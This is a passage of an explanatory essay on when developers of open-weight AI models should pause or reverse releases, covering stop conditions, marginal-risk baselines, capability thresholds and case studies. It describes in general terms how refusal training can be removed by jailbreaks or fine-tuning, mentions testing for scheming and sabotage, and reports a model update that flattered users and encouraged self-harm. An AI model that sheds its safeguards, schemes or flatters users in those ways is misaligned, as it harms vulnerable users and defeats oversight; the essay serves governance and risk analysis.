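# When to Pause or Reverse an Open-Weight AI Release, and Who Should Get Access Before Then

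## What an open-weight release is and what a stop condition must specify

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Z.AI in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines in the United States have all published open-weight models. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the company keeps the parameters on its own computers and customers use the model over the internet. Open weights let a business adapt a model to its own data and run it on machines it controls. This gives the business more flexibility over hosting and costs than most closed models do, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Outside researchers can also study how the model works internally.

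People who want to do harm have the same freedom, and the developer can neither watch nor stop them. Developers have worried about this since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. One response is staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and decides before each one whether to continue. A stop condition is a finding, specified in advance, that requires the developer to halt the next stage or withdraw access already given. Few developers have written good stop conditions, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a plan for staged release from July 2026, leaves them for a later document.

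### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model computes each answer from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, the model predicts a piece of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. This repeats over trillions of words. Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them on an average prompt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). At two bytes each, the parameters take up roughly two terabytes, which is too much for a laptop but not for a rented server. Anyone with the files and the hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

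Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, at a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Developers use the same technique to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They train it on examples of such requests paired with refusals, until it also refuses similar requests that were not among the examples.

Those refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model does, and users can get around them in two ways. One is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get the model to answer anyway, which can work on both closed and open models. The other is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model on examples of compliance. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, points out that anyone with the weights can undo refusal training this way, even if the model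 resists every jailbreak. Providers of closed models also run filters, separate programs that screen prompts and answers, but someone with a downloaded copy can run the model without them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "open source" for models whose developers release the weights along with essentials such as code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them for any purpose. Most models called open source are only open-weight, meaning that the developer releases the weights alone, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them from scratch.

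### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working. A hosting site can take down a model's page, which makes the model harder to find but does not affect existing copies.

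Modified copies add to the problem. Removing the refusals from a very large model takes skill and computing power, but only one team has to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, notes that such a team can publish its altered version for ordinary users to download.

Legal terms still apply after a model's weights are published. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the company's weights. But such terms can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

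A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights if it publishes them too soon. If it waits too long, it loses time, as do the researchers and businesses that wanted the model, but it can end the delay whenever it chooses by publishing.

### The steps between closed and open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. A staged release of an open-weight model can pass through the five steps below. Hosted access usually runs through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's computers.

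| Step | What the user can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Send prompts and get answers, as a member of a chosen group | Pick the members, log their use, cap its volume, filter prompts and answers, close an account, change or withdraw the model |
| General hosted access | The same, for anyone who signs up | The same, but over many more accounts and with less knowledge of who is behind them |
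| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a variant on the user's own data and run it through the provider | Inspect training data and use, refuse a job, delete a variant, end access |
| White-box access for selected people | Examine the weights and the model's internal activity, and test it without filters | Pick the people, bind them by contract, and end their access if the work runs on the provider's machines |
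| Downloadable weights | All of the above, in private, and pass copies on | Publish terms of use, warnings and corrected versions |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at public download, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down.

The steps can't be ranked on a single scale, however, because white-box access goes deeper than hosted fine-tuning but reaches far fewer people. A provider that gives a researcher a copy of the weights to keep loses technical control over that copy and has to rely on the contract and its choice of researcher. Publication gives everyone access at once, including well-funded criminals, and the provider can't exclude anyone.

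Users can also train refusals away through hosted fine-tuning, so it permits worse misuse than prompts alone, though the provider can see what they do. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer who treats this step as a rehearsal for publication will typically not want to block harmful training data, because the aim is to learn what people would do with the weights. They reason that malicious users would then have little incentive to disguise their data. That seems too hopeful, because somebody with serious plans who knows that the provider keeps logs and that the weights may soon be public has good reason to wait. Little misuse during the rehearsal is therefore rather weak evidence about what will happen after publication.

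Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is an example of this sequence. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered broader access and an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### The six parts of a stop condition

Most written stop conditions derive from an idea that Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023 and calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not ready. These commitments are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve companies. According to the summary in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), nine of the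 policies contain capability thresholds, meaning fixed levels of dangerous ability that call for safeguards or a halt, and nine give conditions for halting deployment.

A complete stop condition states what to measure, the level that triggers it, the allowance for error, who decides, what action follows, and what would lift it.

Suppose the rule is "pause if the model is dangerous", and a model breaks into a simulated company network in two out of ten attempts. The security team calls this dangerous. The product team replies that real networks have people defending them and that the model failed eight times. The rule can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't specify a test, a threshold or who decides. Even if the security team prevails, it is unclear whether to cancel only the publication of the weights or to close existing accounts as well, and when the pause ends.

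Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that addresses much of this. They measure the share of attempts in which a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. They fix the software around the model, the number of attempts, and a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In earlier tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Without a set budget, a developer could pass the test by making it short. For open weights, the choice of model to test also matters. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights by fine-tuning, not only the version that the developer intends to publish.

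This proposal sets the level at any success rate distinguishable from zero, because no model before 2026 had completed the whole attack. Two closed models completed it in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six.

Their allowance for error is less convincing. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, so Anterola and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to find the range of true rates consistent with an observed count. At 95% confidence, two successes in ten are consistent with anything from about 2.5% to 56%. The trigger fires when the lower bound of this range is above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from firing it. But one success in ten gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.25%, so a single success still fires the trigger and the allowance has no effect.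 It would have an effect if the lower bound had to exceed 5%. GPT-5.5's two successes, with a lower bound of about 2.5%, would then not fire the trigger, while Mythos Preview's six, with a lower bound of about 26%, would.

A stop rule must also specify which end of the range it uses. A rule based on the lower end halts a release once testers have shown the danger, while one based on the upper end halts it until they have ruled the danger out. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 31%, and it would take 72 straight failures to bring the upper end below 5%. The lower end may be tolerable for hosted access, because the provider can cut it off later. The upper end is the better choice for publishing weights, which cannot be reversed. Karnofsky makes a similar allowance with a buffer that triggers the commitment when tests suggest that a model is getting near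 the dangerous capability.

The developer usually decides whether a stop condition has been met. Karnofsky found two company policies that involved the board or the staff at large, along with plans for outside audits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and has regulators run the access tiers. Whoever decides needs a clear threshold, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) requires that experts who examine the results agree on whether the model has crossed it. Outsiders could check much of the network-attack trigger today, but Anterola and colleagues know of no body that could enforce it across companies. California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

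The action has to name the access step it affects. The same model does more harm through some steps than through others. Anterola and colleagues express this as a multiplier on expected harm, which is 1 for a public API, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. A finding can therefore justify holding back the weights while hosted access continues. Company policies are often vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a policy that requires protection against "a determined actor" without defining the term, and that does not specify whether a biological trigger alone activates all the protections.

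Developers tend to neglect the lifting condition. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release "pending re-evaluation", which specifies a procedure but not the result that would end the suspension. That result might be a lower score, a safeguard that survives attack, or proof that defenders have fixed the flaws the model can exploit. If no such result is specified, a pause is likely to end when commercial pressure becomes strong enough.

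Omissions from stop conditions have already mattered. When GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's written cyber threshold, OpenAI added safeguards and a trusted access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered no protocol, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic did restrict the model to selected organisations, and Zhang cites this as an example of a threshold at work. Anterola and colleagues read the policy more persuasively, finding that no rule required the restriction. Anthropic did have a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold.

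### What can trigger a stop, and four rival rules

Three kinds of event can set off a stop condition. The first is a gain in capability, where further training or a new tool lets a model do something it could not do before. The second is a change in accessibility, where people need less money, hardware or skill to use an ability the model already had, perhaps because somebody has compressed the model to run on a single graphics card. The third is a new evaluation result for an unchanged model. For example, testers give it a larger budget and it completes an attack it used to fail. The kind of event affects when developers need to re-test. Tse and colleagues tell developers to re-test after a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools or mode of release. That would catch most gains in capability, but it would miss a compressed copy made by someone other than the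 developer.

There are four competing rules for filling in the six parts. The most permissive test of the model itself allows a developer to publish unless the release adds to the risk that existing models and tools already pose. A stricter rule sets levels of dangerous capability in advance and withholds the weights of any model that reaches them, regardless of what else people can download. Thinking Machines would widen access only as defences against misuse improve. Others would keep weights open and use other governance tools against the harm; *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) summarises their case.

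## Release unless the model adds to existing risk

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download several capable models. If a developer withholds another model of the same strength, the attacker will use one of those, and the researchers and businesses who wanted the new model will go without. This is the main argument for judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to the baseline of existing models and tools.

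Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating the chance that a given model will cause one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that comparing models can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted this approach in its 2024 report on open weights. It wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but monitor them and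 stay ready to act.

### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

The framework behind this rule comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about the danger of the same models. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but much of that information is already on the internet.

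Their analysis of sexual images made without the subject's consent shows how the six steps work. The first step is to identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. In this case, the misusers are mostly individuals and online groups who make images of people they know or of public figures. The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. The third step is to assess existing defences, such as a nonprofit that coordinates takedowns across platforms.

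The analyst looks for evidence that open models add risk only at the fourth step, and in this case there was plenty. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and others could then make the pictures without any special skill. The fifth step is to assess how easily society can defend against the added risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible, although platforms could still remove the fine-tuned versions and the images. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk.

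They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Those assumptions have looked less safe since April 2026. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that month that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Defenders got access to Mythos Preview first, but only because the model was closed and Anthropic could choose its users.

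Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. A developer could easily treat this missing evidence as evidence of safety. NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

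Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It has no method for weighing added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Even so, two developers have since made marginal risk the main test for publishing weights.

### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. In its launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), the company wrote that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. The company therefore focused on whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models' image and audio handling, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

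Staff ran three sets of internal tests. The first tested the models' knowledge of cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broader range of harmful requests, including tasks that involve using software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in text, images and audio, across 17 languages.

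Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons and hacking abilities. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated.

The company also trained helpful-only variants of both models, which comply with harmful requests, to find out what the models could do without refusals. It reported that these variants gave no new uplift (improvement in what a person can do) on weapons and cyber tasks, and concluded that releasing Inkling was not likely to add material risk.

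The published safety scores come from only two tests, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. Both measure resistance to harmful prompts, and FORTRESS also measures how often a model still answers harmless ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with five open-weight models: GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Kimi, K2.5 and K2.6. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling-Small with six: Qwen3.5, MiMo V2.5, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. Both cards also list three closed models.

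| | FORTRESS, harmful prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Its five open comparison models | 36.0–77.6% | 90.0–98.5% | 98.5–99.8% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Its six open comparison models | 32.0–86.3% | 90.1–99.2% | 97.4–99.4% |

These scores mostly measure refusals, which anyone who downloads the weights can remove, as Thinking Machines accepts. On weapons, hacking and loss of control, the company published only a written conclusion. It gave no scores for the helpful-only variants, did not name the models it compared them with, and did not define "material", so outsiders can't tell whether Inkling passed easily or narrowly.

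The verdict is still probably right. GLM 5.2, whose weights were already public, beat Inkling on every reasoning and coding benchmark in the Inkling card. The widest gap was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, where GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. Inkling could still be better at hacking, but that would be surprising. Inkling-Small is easier to run, since a compressed copy fits on one high-end graphics processor while Inkling needs four. But DeepSeek V4 Flash was about the same size as Inkling-Small and, according to the Inkling-Small card, had the same score on a general index of ability.

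Even a model that is no more capable than its rivals can add some risk. Williams and colleagues examine companies that relax their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. They find that total misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They doubt that all three conditions hold in practice. The argument that matching a rival adds no risk is even weaker for accidental harm, which tends to grow with the number of users. Handshake AI's tests could show that Inkling responds to suicidal users no worse than other open models do, but Inkling could still add to the harm if it attracts people who would not otherwise have used such a model.

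### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes the kind of numbers that Thinking Machines left out. It covers an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, built for writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared the model with three others chosen to represent what was already available: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On the hacking tasks, each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes and needed to succeed only once. The table shows some of the results.

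| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking-competition challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box: practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private software-exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| WMDP-Bio: hazardous biological knowledge | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
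| BioLP-Bench: finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting virus experiments | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |

Meta concluded that Code World Model performed at or below the level of other open models, rated its risk "moderate", and published the weights. Meta also tested the model's honesty under pressure. It did about as well as Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, but far worse than gpt-oss-120b.

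Because Meta published its scores, readers can judge how strong the evidence is. None of the models fully compromised a Hack The Box machine, so that test gives little indication of which is more dangerous. Cybench has only 40 challenges. If they are a random sample of hacking tasks and the two models' results are independent, the 95% range for the difference in scores runs from Code World Model doing about 22 points worse than gpt-oss-120b to doing 17 points better. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take roughly 600 challenges.

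Meta did no malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. OpenAI had done such fine-tuning on its gpt-oss models. Meta's assumption is hard to defend for open weights, since a single expert team could fine-tune the model and share the result with everyone else. Meta acknowledges the gap and plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future assessments.

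Whether the virology result counts against release depends on the baseline. Code World Model scored below all three open models, so by that comparison it added no risk. But it roughly matched human experts, who scored 22% on the same test. A rule that compared models with experts might have treated the model's score as a reason to stop the release.

### The rising baseline

The main objection to the rule is that each open release permanently becomes part of the baseline for later ones. Inkling had been out for only fifteen days when Thinking Machines listed it among the comparison models for Inkling-Small.

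Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability, and that a developer may publish any model that scores up to 5 points higher than the best open model at the time. The next five releases score 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. All five are allowed, although the last scores 25 points higher than the original model. If a model that scores 60 can break into a typical company, developers following this rule would have released one without any warning from the rule.

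In *marginal risk is bs*, a 2026 blog post, the AI researcher David Krueger notes that developers can get round such a limit by taking smaller steps. In the example, a developer with a 65-point model could publish four weaker versions first and then the full model, and each would pass. Krueger also argues that the increases add up across developers, so ten companies each adding 1% a month would together add 10%. That is right if the companies build on one another's releases or if their models help with different attacks. But if ten companies published 45-point models in the same week, the best available score would rise by only 5 points.

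Supporters of open weights can't easily dismiss this objection, because people who accept marginal risk as a tool also raise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk one way to assess open models, but warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says comparing a new model with existing ones is useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open releases against earlier open releases.

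Company policies allow the problem to arise. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked Google DeepMind down for allowing such comparisons to justify deployment. OpenAI's policy is more careful than most. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

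Meta's framework of February 2025 shows this weakness most clearly. Williams and colleagues report that a model reaches the framework's critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Once two models can each make an attack possible, neither is essential, so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its negligence made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

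### Can a different baseline solve the problem?

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) describes two kinds of baseline. One includes the most dangerous models already available, while the other is a world without modern AI, such as one with the technology of 2023. Chen and Alaga found that developers often don't specify which kind they are using, and recommend that developers do so.

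The simplest fix is to freeze the baseline at a chosen date. If it stays at 40 in the example, with the same 5-point allowance, the developer can publish the 45-point model but not the 50-point one. But if a developer outside the scheme then publishes a model that scores 60, the frozen baseline would still block a 50-point model, even though attackers already have something better. That abandons the main argument for using marginal risk. A frozen baseline of 40 with an allowance of 5 is also equivalent to a fixed capability threshold of 45.

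A cumulative cap is more flexible. Developers might limit each release to 5 points and the total increase to 15, which would stop the 60-point model. But somebody would have to keep count across all companies and decide who gets to use the remaining allowance, and a developer who ignored the cap could use it up for everyone. Tse and colleagues recommend only that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. Such reviews would at least reveal the increase, but Tse and colleagues set no figure at which it must stop. Krueger mentions a limit on the rate of increase, which he had not seen anybody propose. A limit of 10 points a year would delay the 55-point model if the first two came out in the same year, and would give defenders time to adapt, but it would also require a shared count across companies.

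The third option is to compare people who have the model with people who have only search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate this baseline. Analysts break an attack into parts and use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate each part without language models, then estimate how much language models add. This baseline doesn't rise when another AI model comes out, so the comparison would reveal the 25-point increase in the example. However, it also counts risk that earlier models already created as part of each new model's risk.

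Whichever baseline a developer uses, the size of the existing risk also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also warns against counting competitors' expected releases in the baseline, since each company could then justify acting recklessly by saying that the others will.

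These repairs can't replace the comparison with current open models, which is still the best guide to what withholding a particular model would achieve. But that comparison can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, so a developer also needs a frozen or non-AI baseline. The two comparisons can conflict. A new model may add nothing to a level of risk that is already far too high. Blocking it would then do little good, but publishing it would make it harder to reduce the risk later. NTIA said that its use of marginal risk did not mean it was wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

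### What would trigger a pause

Neither Thinking Machines nor Meta has published a full stop condition based on marginal risk, but their assessments suggest what one would contain. For each threat, testers would compare a helpful-only variant of the new model with the strongest model people can already download, also with its refusals removed, using the same tools and budget for both. The condition would be met if the new model scored higher by more than a stated limit, such as the 5 points in the example. The limit would be lower for threats where each point means more harm.

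The developer would allow for error by pausing unless the tests ruled out an increase above the limit. Meta's Cybench result alone would not have met that standard, because it is consistent with an increase of 17 points.

Thinking Machines and Meta each made their own decision, and under this rule developers would probably still do so. If a developer publishes its tests, outsiders could check part of the work by downloading the baseline models and repeating the tests on them. A finding that the model adds to existing risk would stop the developer from publishing the weights but not from offering hosted access.

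The condition for lifting a pause is the weakest part of this rule. A pause would end as soon as another developer published a model close enough in ability, even if defenders were no better prepared. If the best open model scored 40, a developer holding back a model that scored 50 could release it once a competitor published one that scored 45. The least cautious developer would therefore determine how long the others paused.

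## Stop at fixed levels of dangerous capability

A developer can avoid the rising baseline by setting a threshold that does not depend on what others have published. In the earlier example, a fixed threshold of 50 would stop the release of the 50-point model whatever competitors had released. People who favour this rule think that nobody should be able to freely download a model with certain abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. In their view, if another developer has already published such a model, that is a problem to deal with and does not justify releasing another.

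Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues made an early case for this in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open-sourcing had until then brought large net benefits for most software and most AI. But they thought some models likely to appear soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first.

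Openness makes ordinary software safer because people who find a flaw can report it, maintainers fix it, and users install the fix. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to AI. Developers often can't cleanly repair a dangerous behaviour in a model, and nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy switch to a safer version. Some of the harm would also fall outside computers, where defences take longer to build. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best, while a software company can issue a patch within days.

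Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as letting selected researchers study a model through a special interface. With these alternatives, less is lost by withholding weights, though they do little for a business that wants to run the model on its own machines.

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers of access with thresholds between them. Their paper does not set the level at which a model becomes too capable to publish, and they want government AI safety institutes to take the lead in developing the thresholds. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Archives of sensitive medical data, such as UK Biobank, already work this way. Other researchers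 could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might not qualify for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The verified-download tier looks like the weakest part of this plan. If 200 researchers receive the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly within about a week. For a model above a capability threshold for biological weapons, a sandbox is safer than verified downloads.

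Common thresholds would at least stop developers from treating similar models in opposite ways. Özcan and colleagues cite a case from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially raising the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an update to its open-weight model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive, because general benchmarks don't measure weapons-related ability and Anthropic had not disclosed its tests.

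### What developers count as too dangerous

Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have all published open-weight models, have thresholds in their safety frameworks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in the version Meta applied in April 2026, has three levels: "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". Meta may release a "high" model only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" level with a similar function, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has "critical capability levels". The table gives the lowest level at which each company requires or recommends extra protection.

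| | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, "high" | The model could substantially contribute to small groups with low or moderate skill making known medium-impact weapons, or to skilled groups making high-impact or new ones | The model could substantially contribute to a very damaging break-in at an organisation with typical security, to exploiting flaws that experts would need a month or more to find, or to fraud on a very large scale |
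| OpenAI, "High" | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations |
| Google DeepMind, first uplift level | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm at severe scale | The model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add to expected harm at severe scale |

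OpenAI's biological threshold measures models against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Meta similarly counts an outcome as catastrophic only if people could not already cause it with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. A competitor's new release therefore doesn't loosen either threshold. Meta still reserves "critical" partly for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so two similar models could each avoid that rating because the other exists. But a model is already "high" if it is a material factor in an attack, and several models can meet that test at once.

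Meta's cyber threshold has a test procedure that outsiders could follow. Testers begin with simple challenges, each with one target and few defences, and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and stops testing. This first screen is fairly sensitive, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would solve about 75% of them within ten.

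A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta holds back the planned deployment until staff have run harder tests. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts without setting off the standard alarms. A working attack on a critical flaw in popular software would also make the rating final.

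Meta gives no comparable figure for biological and chemical ability. It compares the model with domain experts where it can, and may add red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people. It does give numbers for the safeguards. As an illustration, a model above "moderate or lower" should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could support the development of biological weapons. Under a typical range of attacks on the safeguards, the requirement drops to 40%, so a model could give unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the attacked requests and still pass.

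Meta uses the same three levels for open and hosted models, but the tests are stricter for open weights. Before publishing weights, or offering hosted fine-tuning, Meta gives the model extra training in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an outsider could make it. Meta must also judge whether the safeguards would hold against an attacker who can continue the training. Filters and account monitoring can bring a hosted model's "high" rating down to an acceptable remaining risk, but only safeguards that survive retraining count for a downloadable model. Until developers have such safeguards, they should not release the weights of a model rated "high".

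OpenAI roughly followed this approach in 2025, when it published gpt-oss after concluding that even a version it had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible stayed below its "High" threshold. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft of the weights once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. That protection would be pointless if Google published the weights, as it does with its Gemma models.

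In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 that sets two lines for each danger. Crossing the yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing the red line calls for suspending development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent models that year, several of them open-weight, and found that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. It could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Since nobody can control the deployment of a downloaded model, a developer that took the yellow line seriously could not have released some of these models' weights.

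### Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

Meta's Muse Spark is the clearest test so far of how such a threshold affects an open release. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 as a closed model that ran the Meta AI assistant. The company gave API access only to selected partners, which made the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, according to Fortune (2026). Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

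Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (28 April) concluded that without safeguards the model had probably reached "high" chemical and biological risk. Staff could not rule out that a public release without safeguards would contribute materially to the attacks described in the framework. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 49.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

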